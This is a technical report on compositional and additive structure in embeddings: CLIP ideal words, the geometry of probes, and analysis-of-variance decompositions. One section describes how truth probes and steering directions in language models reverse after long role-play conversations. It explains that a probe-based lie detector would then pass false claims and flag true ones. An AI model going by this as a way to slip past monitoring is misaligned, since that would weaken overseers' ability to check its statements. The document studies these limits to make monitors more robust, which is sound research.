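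Ideal words beat real words in every comparison. On MIT-States they even beat the pair vectors they approximate, so the interaction they discard must have hurt more than it helped. Perhaps the text encoder produces odd vectors for rare adjective-noun pairs, and averaging smooths them out.

On UT Zappos, ideal words give the correct material more often than the pair captions do, but the correct pair less often. Multiplying the last two columns gives the rate at which both parts would be correct if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. For the pair captions on UT Zappos, this is 9.5%, well below the actual 12.4%, so representing material and shoe type together improves accuracy on the pair. On MIT-States, the product equals the actual rate of 7.7%, so there was no such advantage to lose by representing the two parts separately.

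Averaging can also remove an unwanted part of an embedding. When CLIP tries to tell land birds from water birds in the Waterbirds collection, it relies too much on the background. Trager and colleagues wrote each bird caption with several land and water backgrounds and averaged the embeddings over the backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. A method designed for debiasing reached 68.8% in the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour and the unwanted part is gender, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, compared with 76.1% for the debiasing method, but average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

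The most direct use of the rule about differences was a search for photos of one particular garment. To find "a person wearing *this* shirt sitting on a couch", the researchers took the text vector for the sentence with an ordinary "shirt", subtracted the average image vector of shirts, and added the average image vector of five photos of the shirt in question. Each search scored one divided by the rank of the right photo. The mean score was 0.37, compared with 0.28 for PALAVRA, which trains a new token for each garment, and 0.18 for the text alone. Without the subtraction, the mean score was 0.22. So swapping one shirt for another shifts CLIP's vectors in roughly the same way in different sentences, and a shift measured on images also works on text.

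### A green house and a greenhouse

Trager and colleagues also fed sums into Stable Diffusion, which generates images from the output of a text encoder. With the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", "house" changes the meaning of "green", and the images tend toward greenhouses. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and gave the generator the sum of the mean and the ideal words for "green" and "house". It produced houses painted green, because "green" is just a colour with most objects.

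They also computed "green" with all the weight on "house", as in the (3, 4) of the toy example. Amplifying that version made the pictures look more like greenhouses. Here they joined the encoder's vectors for all the tokens into one long vector instead of using a single vector per phrase. This experiment therefore comes closer than the others to the hidden states of words, but its evidence comes from looking at the pictures.

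The pictures show that the sum is useful, but also that the parts interact. The sum for "green house" produced a different image from the original prompt, which would not have happened if the phrase's vector were additive. Sets of phrases that included an idiom ("cold shoulder", "big apple" or "black friday") were also measurably further from additive than similar sets of literal phrases. Adding a third part for the setting worked with "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed with "underwater" and "in a volcano".

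### How close the phrase vectors are to sums

The paper makes the size of the interaction harder to work out than it should be. By the printed formula, the average squared distance between a phrase vector and its best additive approximation is 0.23 on MIT-States and 0.16 on UT Zappos. The average squared distance between two phrase vectors is 0.78 and 0.58, respectively. The variance around the mean is half that distance, 0.39 and 0.29, so the interaction would account for 59% and 55% of the variance in CLIP's phrase vectors, and the additive part for less than half.

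The same calculation gives an impossible result for a version of CLIP with random weights. On UT Zappos, its interaction would be 0.10, but its variance is only 0.07. The interaction can't exceed the variance, because the best sum fits at least as well as the mean, which is itself a sum with every ideal word set to zero. If the first set of figures gives plain distances instead of squared ones, the contradiction disappears, and the trained model's interaction shrinks to about 14% and 9% of the variance. A later measurement also favours this reading. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that sums of concept vectors, for properties such as colour and shape, account for 88–90% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors for objects.

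Some of the additivity does not come from training. Trager and colleagues find it in untrained encoders, and the random baseline of Uselis and colleagues reaches 56–80%. Phrases like "a red car" and "a red house" share a word, and even a random network processes that word similarly each time. Training matters more when the phrases have no words in common. The words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" form a regular pattern in the trained CLIP but not in the random one, and the same is true of countries and their capitals.

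CLIP is also a favourable case for additivity. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared the vector of a two-word phrase with the sum of the vectors for its words. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for word2vec and 0.79 for BERT, and the text encoders of image-text models such as CLIP came close to word2vec, plausibly because training to match captions to images rewards detecting keywords more than working out how they fit together.

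### Image vectors and curved spaces

Since 2023, researchers have extended ideal words from captions to images. This is difficult because photos of some combinations, such as blue dogs, hardly exist, and every photo contains things that its label leaves out. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) averages over many images of each combination, giving more weight to those that match their caption well.

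They also take the shape of the space into account. CLIP compares only the directions of vectors, so its embeddings effectively lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere is usually not on the sphere. Their method finds the mean point $\mu$ of the embeddings on the sphere and maps every embedding to the flat plane that touches the sphere there. It computes and adds the ideal words in that plane, then maps the result back:

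$$u_z = \text{Exp}_\mu(v_{z_1} + \dots + v_{z_k})$$

Here $\text{Exp}_\mu$ maps the plane to the sphere. In flat space, it only adds the mean, and the definition reduces to that of Trager and colleagues.

Berasi and colleagues conclude that straight sums are not enough for images. The clearest comparison is in the supplement to *Not Only Text*, which tests MERU, a model whose embeddings lie on a hyperbolic (negatively curved) surface. The score combines accuracy on pairs that occur in the training images with accuracy on new pairs. On MIT-States, straight sums scored 9.1, sums that follow the curve 13.7, and ordinary captions 13.2. With CLIP, the curved sums scored nearly twice as high as ordinary captions on UT Zappos (29.3 against 15.3) but lower on MIT-States (23.4 against 26.3). The sums had the advantage of using labelled training images, which the ordinary captions did not use.

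The failures show that an average over contexts keeps whatever usually appears with the part. Pictures generated from "tiger" plus "horse" came out close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" close to a bear. Adding the vector for "boat" seems to add water too, even to a desert.

In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) tested whether one needs to add the parts' embeddings by instead scoring each image against the attribute and the object separately and adding the two scores. With every pair in MIT-States as a candidate, this raised the combined score from 9.4 to 10.9 for the larger of their CLIP models. The method also worked for DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text, so additive structure does not seem to require training on language. On UT Zappos, however, CLIP's score dropped from 16.4 to 8.0.

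This comparison is less informative about additivity than it looks, because with a plain dot product the two methods would give identical scores, since $x \cdot (a + o) = x \cdot a + x \cdot o$. The differences come from how each method centres and rescales the vectors. Vaish and colleagues attribute the UT Zappos result to the dataset's narrow range, since its images vary little and its materials are closely tied to types of shoe. When they stretched the vectors to spread them more evenly, the separate scores rose to 13.8, still below 16.7 for the recombined pairs, while a version that averages on the curved surface itself reached 22.8. This supports their explanation, although the stretching changes more than the amount of variation.

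For the same CLIP model, using only the object's vector raised accuracy in the worst group from 48.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 69.2% to 86.9% on CelebA, far larger gains than those of 2023. But here the object's vector is roughly the average of a class's training images, and assigning an image to the nearest class average can work well even if the embeddings are not additive.

### Which colour goes with which object

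A red cube next to a blue sphere involves the same four concepts as a blue cube next to a red sphere. If a scene's vector were the sum of its concepts, both scenes would have the same one:

$$\text{red} + \text{cube} + \text{blue} + \text{sphere} = \text{blue} + \text{cube} + \text{red} + \text{sphere}$$

Uselis and colleagues measured how CLIP represents scenes with two objects, like the earlier example of the red bike and the blue house. They approximated each scene's vector first as a sum of whole objects, such as "red cube", and then as a sum of single concepts. The table gives the share of variance that each sum explains. The higher figure in each range comes from letting an object's vector depend on its position in the scene.

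| Encoder | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 90–92% | 83–84% |
| Untrained, text | 47–69% | 39–56% |
| CLIP, images | 75–84% | 30–71% |
| Untrained, images | 47–53% | 14–34% |

The additive model works well at the level of objects. In tests of CLIP on computer-generated images of simple shapes, researchers subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's. The result almost always matched the intended new scene.

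A sum of concept vectors can explain most of the variance in text embeddings without preserving the meaning of a phrase. Subtracting the concept vectors from CLIP's text embeddings reduced a probe's accuracy at naming the concepts from 100% to 6%, but its accuracy at naming the objects fell only from 100% to 99%. The small remainder therefore contains the information about which colour belongs to which shape.

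The remainder may not follow a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of concepts, then tested them on objects that had not appeared in training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but for the image encoder they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned much of the interaction between concepts separately for each combination, a little like Zadrozny's lookup tables.

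Transformers that the same team trained from scratch on artificial scenes did learn to handle unseen objects, after training on enough of the possible objects. The best simple description of their vectors was a sum of concept vectors plus a product of concept vectors. This fits with *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), which argues that a model must have additive representations to recognize each property perfectly in combinations it has never seen. Recognizing that something is red and something is a cube is easier than knowing that the cube is the red thing, and the harder task adds the product to the sum. In the product, "red" contributes the same vector whatever the shape, but its effect on the total depends on the vector it multiplies.

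## The case that linear structure itself changes with context

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a language model represents a concept, such as truth, as a direction in the space of its hidden states. It makes two claims about a concept's direction $w$. Projecting a hidden state $h$ onto $w$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $w$ to $h$ makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present:

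$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w$$

A linear probe reads a concept from a direction in the vector space, and steering changes the concept by moving the vector along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is compatible with high contextuality. "Bank" can have a different vector in every sentence, as long as a step in a given direction means the same thing wherever it occurs. Additive embeddings rely on something similar, since each part has to contribute the same vector everywhere.

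A weaker view is that such directions exist but hold only within a range of contexts, and outside that range the same projection can mean something else. The best evidence comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Right and wrong answers that fell on opposite sides of a direction at the start of a conversation could switch sides by the end. The reversal is clear in the few conversations the paper tested, but it is doubtful whether the direction represented truth in the first place.

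### Measuring a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 90% of their generic questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the right and wrong answers, then

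$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right]$$

If the right answer to the question about sound scores 2 and the wrong one scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the wrong answers lie further in the "factual" direction than the right ones.

The question sets have equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" correct answers, so the gains and losses from a direction that only tracked the word "Yes" would cancel out.

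General drift that adds the same vector to every hidden state can't change the margin either, because the score is linear. Each term equals $w \cdot (h(q, a^+) - h(q, a^-))$, so the added vector cancels. A conversation can reverse the margin only by changing the difference between the two answers' hidden states.

### The opposite-day control

Lampinen and colleagues trained the first version of the classifier only on questions with no text before them. They then tested it after a short prompt that declares an "opposite day" and gives two wrong answers as examples, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for new science questions turned negative, as did the margin along a similar direction for ethics. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

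This is weak evidence against a stable truth direction. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the classifier may have learned which answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a second classifier on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labeling answers by their truth. A direction for the expected answer would mislabel the opposite-day examples, so the second classifier could not rely on it. The conversation results below are for this second classifier.

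### What happens over a conversation

The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, as if it had. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

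| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The "right" answer to a question about the model's consciousness is open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case. The generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the classifier still worked on those questions after the conversation. But the reversal appeared in nearly every layer from which they could read factuality at all, starting a little over a third of the way up, so it did not depend on that choice.

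Who had written the conversation also made little difference. When the researchers put the user's side of the consciousness conversation to Gemma itself, with small adjustments to fit its replies, the margin changed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back.

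Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and it moved only somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. So the topic alone does not explain the reversal. The change was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, though the smallest model may simply be worse at following a long text.

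For steering, the team used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer. With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely.

The study covers only a few conversations because each one needed its own set of questions. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result but answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test the other results on it. The main probe reads hidden states after the answer is already in place, which makes it hard to test whether the direction influences the answer. The steering experiment doesn't test this because it used a different direction at a different position.

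### Words that take on the geometry of a prompt

A year earlier, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, had shown that a prompt can rearrange the vectors of ordinary words. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid and listed the words reached on a random walk across it. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list. After enough steps, the model mostly predicted words that were neighbours on the grid. When they averaged each word's recent vectors and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation, the plot looked like the grid.

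They measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, |h_i - h_j|^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the list grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply.

The result was different for days of the week, which language models tend to arrange in a ring. When Park and colleagues gave the model a ring with the days in a scrambled order, the usual ring remained in the two main directions and the scrambled one appeared in the third and fourth. Because the prompt added new structure without removing the old, this result is easier to reconcile with stable directions than the rearranged grid is.

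Even the grid may form without any direction changing its meaning. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* traces it to attention heads that copy information from the previous token. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector includes a little of each neighbour's vector. For example, suppose a walk goes around a ring of ten words, whose vectors start out random, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. If we add to each word's vector the average of its two neighbours' original vectors, adjacent words have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and all others 0. These similarities reproduce the ring, although each word always contributes the same vector to its neighbours.

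Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads destroyed the grid in Llama and cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Switching off 32 heads of another type, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the list, cut accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. The grid is therefore not sufficient for good predictions and may only be a by-product of copying. The copying heads work from the first few words onward, and it is still unexplained why the grid becomes visible only much later.

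Models also make little use of the new geometry. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grids in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then gave the models examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. On a grid of 16 words, the models reached about 40% accuracy. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

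### How much of a vector comes from the preceding text

Context also has a large effect on hidden states in ordinary writing, not just in unusual text like random walks. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. Some of this would occur by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states.

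Context can make up a large share of a vector without changing what a direction means. Lubana and colleagues trained a network to split each vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. The predictable part made up 74–80% of the reconstructed vector by length but explained only 11–17% of the variance, probably because it changes slowly from one token to the next. If context adds nearly the same vector to neighbouring tokens, the differences between them barely change, and neither would a margin like the one Lampinen and colleagues used.

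The effect of context also depends on the kind of text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the path of Gemma 2 27B's hidden states from token to token and measured the angle at each turn. In the middle layers, the paths for new test walks became straighter as the random walk in the context got longer, and the model's predictions improved as the paths straightened. Natural text also gave straighter paths than shuffled text. In prompts made of question-and-answer examples, however, the paths did not straighten consistently, even when the model solved the task. Geometry found in one kind of prompt may therefore not hold in another.

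### Did the probe find the wrong direction?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that truth has a stable direction and that the probe found a different one. A probe learns whatever feature separates its training examples, and that feature may not track truth on other data.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers a neat example of how this can happen. The prompts list facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", followed by a question about one of them. Changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the last hidden state in a certain direction, which one could easily take for a "Bob rather than Alice" direction. But when the text mentions Bob first, the same change of question moves the state almost exactly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.82 to −0.93 in three models. What stays the same is the order of mention. Zhou models the hidden state for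 a question $q$ in a context $C$ as

$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon$$

where $c_C$ depends only on the context, $a_p$ only on whether the question concerns the first, second or a later fact, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error.

Under this model, the step from the first fact to the second is $a_2 - a_1$ in every text. Zhou averaged that step over many texts and added it to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. The models answered with the second fact of the new list, and other steps worked similarly. The success rate over all steps was 84% in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at most 0.01% for random directions. The order of mention therefore has a partly stable linear code, although a probe for names would appear to flip.

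Truth probes fail in similar ways. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, these probes classified negated statements almost perfectly backwards. They were plausibly detecting whether the city and the country belong together, and when they do, adding "not" makes the statement false. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

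Poulis and colleagues also compared the best probes for simple facts with and without a request that the model judge the statement, and found them almost perpendicular. This alone doesn't prove that the request changed the model's representation, because perpendicular probes can both work on the same representation. If truth affects two entries of a vector equally, for example, one probe can use only the first entry and the other only the second. The stronger evidence is that probes trained without the request lost much of their accuracy when it was added, at least in some layers.

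Training on more varied data can recover a more general direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying did worse than chance on ordinary kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Similarly, in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), the direction that marked agreement shifted gradually from turn to turn within conversations, but a single direction fitted to all the turns together was still usable.

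Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in their training data, but no conversations like those that later reversed the margin. A better test would train a probe on disputed questions before and after many conversations, then try it on new conversations. If it worked there, the 2026 result would be a fault of the original probe. If no such probe worked, there would be a much stronger case that the direction holds only in some contexts.

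### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role, and doubt that its underlying knowledge or "beliefs" have changed. The scripted argument supports this explanation, since knowledge is unlikely to reverse every time the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also supports it, since a story doesn't commit the model to the views in it.

This suggests that the probe may measure whether an answer is true *according to the current speaker*. On opposite day the speaker knows the truth and says the reverse, so a direction with this meaning would pass the control. In the chakra conversation the speaker seems to hold false views about chakras but ordinary views about sound in space, which would produce a negative margin on the chakra questions and a positive one on the sound questions. The direction would mean the same thing throughout. Nobody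 has tested this interpretation directly, but it fits the results better than a general change in how the model represents truth.

Separate evidence also suggests that playing a role leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score false statements that each figure would have believed, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character replies raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by the statements 14% of the time.

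The probes could detect larger changes. Training the model on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave far beyond medicine, raised the probes' scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. After this training, the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

Role-play still had some effect on the probe scores. When a prompt assigned the role, scores fell for every kind of statement, but for all 15 historical personas they fell less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore found a milder version of the change in Gemma, without the reversal. The two studies used different models, prompts and probes, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

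### Probes, steering and autoencoders fitted on short texts

The role-play explanation is of limited reassurance to someone who wants to monitor a model. After the chakra conversation, a simple lie detector that flags hidden states on the "non-factual" side of a probe would tend to pass false claims about chakras and flag true ones, regardless of what the model still "knows". Drift could also mislead the detector, because it cancels out of the margin but not out of a comparison with a fixed threshold. In the consciousness conversation, for example, both right and wrong answers shifted toward the non-factual side.

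Finding directions without labels does not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions without using labelled answers. After a conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance, even on generic facts.

The more promising remedy is to fit and test probes on the kinds of text they will be used on, but training on long texts takes far more resources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it took 22 times as much as training on short ones. Redesigned probes trained only on short texts came close to the results of long-text training, with a test error of 2.53% compared with 2.38%, so length is a manageable problem. Good results on long documents do not show that a probe can handle the separate problem of a long conversation that draws the model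 into a role.

Steering directions need the same checks at several points in a conversation and on several topics. If the researchers had tested only the consciousness conversation, they would have wrongly concluded that their steering direction was safe to use late in a conversation.

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at snippets of text where it is active, then assume the label holds everywhere. But some features blend two senses of a word, and a feature's meaning could also change over a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not test autoencoders, so the second problem is inferred from their probe results.

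Lubana and colleagues object more directly. The training objective of a standard autoencoder adds up a separate penalty for each token, which they show amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that about the same number are active at each position. But in real text, neighbouring vectors are strongly related, and the number of dimensions the vectors occupy grows with position.

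Lubana and colleagues' alternative, which separates the predictable part from the new part, recovered the grid from Park and colleagues' random walks, while standard autoencoders recovered it only partly. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next-word predictions in line with the graph for four of nine words. None of the other methods they compared did this for any word. The advantage may be limited to the middle of the network. In a layer about 80% of the way up Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard autoencoders may be well suited to such layers.

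## Whether strong context dependence rules out additive structure

Strong context dependence does not rule out additive structure. A word's vector can be almost completely different in every context and still be the exact sum of a fixed vector for the word and a fixed vector for the context. Additive structure fails only when a context shifts different words in different ways, which self-similarity does not measure. The derivation and two counterexamples below are original to this report, but the algebra comes from standard analysis of variance.

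### Splitting a word's vector into four terms

Take a list of words and a list of contexts, and put every word into every context. Let $x_{w,c}$ be the vector of word $w$ in context $c$, and write it as

$$x_{w,c} = \mu + a_w + b_c + g_{w,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. The word effect $a_w$ is the word's average vector over all contexts minus $\mu$, and the context effect $b_c$ is the average vector of all the words in that context minus $\mu$. The interaction $g_{w,c}$ is the remainder. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) proves that any vectors arranged in such a grid have exactly one split of this kind, and that the same holds for more than two lists.

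The first three terms are the best additive approximation, just as averaging gives the best sum for phrase vectors. Any other sum of a word vector and a context vector differs from them by some $d_w + e_c$. The interaction adds up to zero over all the contexts of a word and over all the words in a context, so its dot products with $d_w + e_c$ also add up to zero over the grid. The total squared error is therefore

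$$\sum_{w,c} |d_w + e_c|^2 + \sum_{w,c} |g_{w,c}|^2$$

which is smallest when $d_w + e_c$ is zero everywhere. No choice of word and context vectors reduces the second sum, so the vectors are additive exactly when the interaction is zero.

The variance splits in the same way:

$$V = V_{\text{word}} + V_{\text{context}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

Each term is the average squared length of the corresponding effect. Two occurrences of one word differ only in their context and interaction effects, so in a full grid the variance within words is $V_{\text{context}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the share of within-word variance grows with depth. If all of that growth came from the context effect, it would be compatible with additivity.

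### Two counterexamples

In example A, the word vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), the context vectors are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the model adds them. In example B, changing the context moves the two words in opposite directions.

| | A, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 1 | B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, −1) |
| Word 2 | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, 0, 3) | (0, 10, −1) | (0, 10, 1) |

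The two vectors for word 1 in A have a dot product of 1 and a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.1. Word 2 gives the same result. Different words in different contexts have a cosine of −0.1, so subtracting this random-word baseline raises self-similarity only to 0.2. Yet the interaction is zero. If the context vectors had length 10 instead of 3, the unadjusted self-similarity would drop to 0.01 and the interaction would still be zero.

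In B, each word has a self-similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. The average vector is the same in both contexts, so the context effect is zero and all of the change in the third number is interaction.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Word variance | 1 | 50 |
| Context variance | 4.5 | 0 |
| Interaction variance | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction as share of total variance | 0 | 1/51 (2%) |
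| Interaction as share of within-word variance | 0 | 100% |

So the vectors with lower self-similarity are the additive ones. In B, if we measure the second context's effect on word 1 and apply it to word 2, we predict (0, 10, −3). The actual vector is (0, 10, 1), so the prediction is off by 4, while leaving word 2 unchanged would be off by only 2.

Self-similarity does put an upper limit on the interaction. For vectors of equal length $\ell$ in $n$ contexts with self-similarity $S$, the within-word variance is

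$$\ell^2 (1 - S)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

and the interaction cannot exceed the average of this over the words. The limit is 4.5 in A, where the interaction uses none of it, and 1 in B, where it uses all of it. A high self-similarity therefore keeps the interaction small compared with the vectors' length, but a low one does not imply that there is any.

*Differences* in self-similarity between words can be more informative. In an additive set, a change of context moves every word by the same amount, so all words have the same within-word variance. If the vectors also have equal lengths, the formula gives all words the same self-similarity. When Cho and colleagues put 800 words into the same templates, some words were more stable than others. That would be evidence of interaction in a model whose vectors all have the same length. In other models, the more stable words may have longer word vectors,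 which the same context effect turns by a smaller angle.

### Two shares for two questions

The interaction's share of the *total* variance measures the loss from replacing every vector with its best additive approximation, while its share of the *within-word* variance measures how far context fails to act in the same way on every word. In B the loss is tiny because nearly all the variance lies between words, but the additive approximation captures none of the effect of context.

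Real models show a milder version of this gap. *Everyone Was Right* compares the same word used as a noun and as a verb, such as "walk", and the same noun used as a subject and as an object, in six causal decoders. In the deepest layer, the word accounts for 19–38% of the variance, its grammatical class or role for 1–3%, and the interaction between the two for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% varies from sentence to sentence. The interaction is a small share of the total variance, but it makes up about 58–75% of what changes when a word switches between noun and verb, and 48–63% when a noun switches between subject and object.

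If becoming a verb moved each of the study's 78 words in an unrelated direction, the interaction would make up about 77/78 of the change, or 99%. The measured percentages are lower, so the verbs do share a common shift, although for nouns and verbs it is the smaller part of each word's change.

The interaction's share of total variance also has a chance level, the value that completely unrelated vectors would give, which is $(n-1)(m-1)/(nm-1)$ for $n$ words and $m$ contexts. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences made from six symbols. One of three hidden Markov chains generated each sequence, choosing each symbol with probabilities that depended on the symbol before it. They averaged the hidden states for each of the 18 pairings of chain and symbol. The interaction's share of the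 variance among these averages rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last. The chance level here is 10/17, or 59%, so very little additive structure was left by the last layer.

In another of their experiments, where the symbols were rolls of a biased die, the share never exceeded 1.3%. The difference makes sense because a model doesn't need the interaction to predict the next roll, which depends on the die but not on the current roll. It does need the interaction to predict the next symbol of a Markov chain, which depends on the chain and the current symbol jointly.

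### Natural text leaves most of the grid empty

The split requires every word to occur in every context, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. *Everyone Was Right* started from 706,323 words of English, but only 78 word forms occurred at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and only 49 nouns occurred at least ten times each as a subject and as an object.

Defining contexts more finely makes this worse. If a context is the full text around a word, each context usually occurs with only one word, so a sum of a word vector and a context vector can fit any embeddings, because the context vector can equal the embedding minus the word vector. The interaction is then zero for a trivial reason, much as Zadrozny's lookup tables make any language compositional.

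Uneven frequencies can also make additive data appear to contain an interaction. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the sum of a word value and a context value. Word A has value 0, word B has 2, context 1 has 0 and context 2 has 2. Word A occurs nine times in context 1 and once in context 2, while word B occurs once in context 1 and nine times in context 2. The average is then 0.2 for word A and for context 1, 3.8 for word B and for context 2, and 2 overall. Word A and context 1 are each 1.8 below the overall average, so the additive estimate for word A in context 1 is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.6, although the actual value is 0.

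Trager and colleagues avoided this in their 2023 proof by requiring the weight of each combination to be the product of the weights of its parts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) has a similar condition. If researchers keep or drop each feature independently of the others, the part that the best additive model of the features' effects misses equals the interaction share. When certain words tend to occur in certain contexts, a joint least-squares fit can still find the best sum of word and context parts, and in the example it would recover the exact numbers. But it can't determine how to divide the variance between words and contexts.

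The interaction is a remainder, so it also picks up sampling noise from the averages. With about 18 occurrences per word and class, and about 65% of the variance coming from individual sentences, each average contains noise worth about 65/18, or 3.6%, of the total variance. Roughly half of that noise would end up in the interaction, nearly as much as the smallest interaction in the study. *Everyone Was Right* therefore splits the occurrences into two halves, computes the interaction in each, and takes the dot product of the two estimates. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it cancels on average and leaves the real interaction, which appears in both.

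Researchers can fill the grid by writing the sentences themselves, some of which will be odd, but they still have to decide what counts as one context. Trager and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the general case. For example, the effects of colour and object might add perfectly within recipes and within car advertisements, while "green" shifts the vector differently in the two. Researchers who studied only recipes would find no interaction, but they would find one if they also varied the kind of text.

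Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used a grid of texts and positions, which natural text can fill because every text of a given length has one token at each position. They wrote hidden states in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 as the sum of a mean, a position effect, a text effect and a remainder. The remainder includes the effect of the word itself, so the size of the remainder does not show whether words and contexts conflict.

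### Why a running sum is not enough

Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a hidden state is literally a sum:

$$h_{w,c} = e_w + \sum_l u_l(w, c)$$

But this sum is over layers, and each update $u_l$ can depend on the word and the context jointly. Additivity requires a sum over *parts* in which each part always contributes the same vector.

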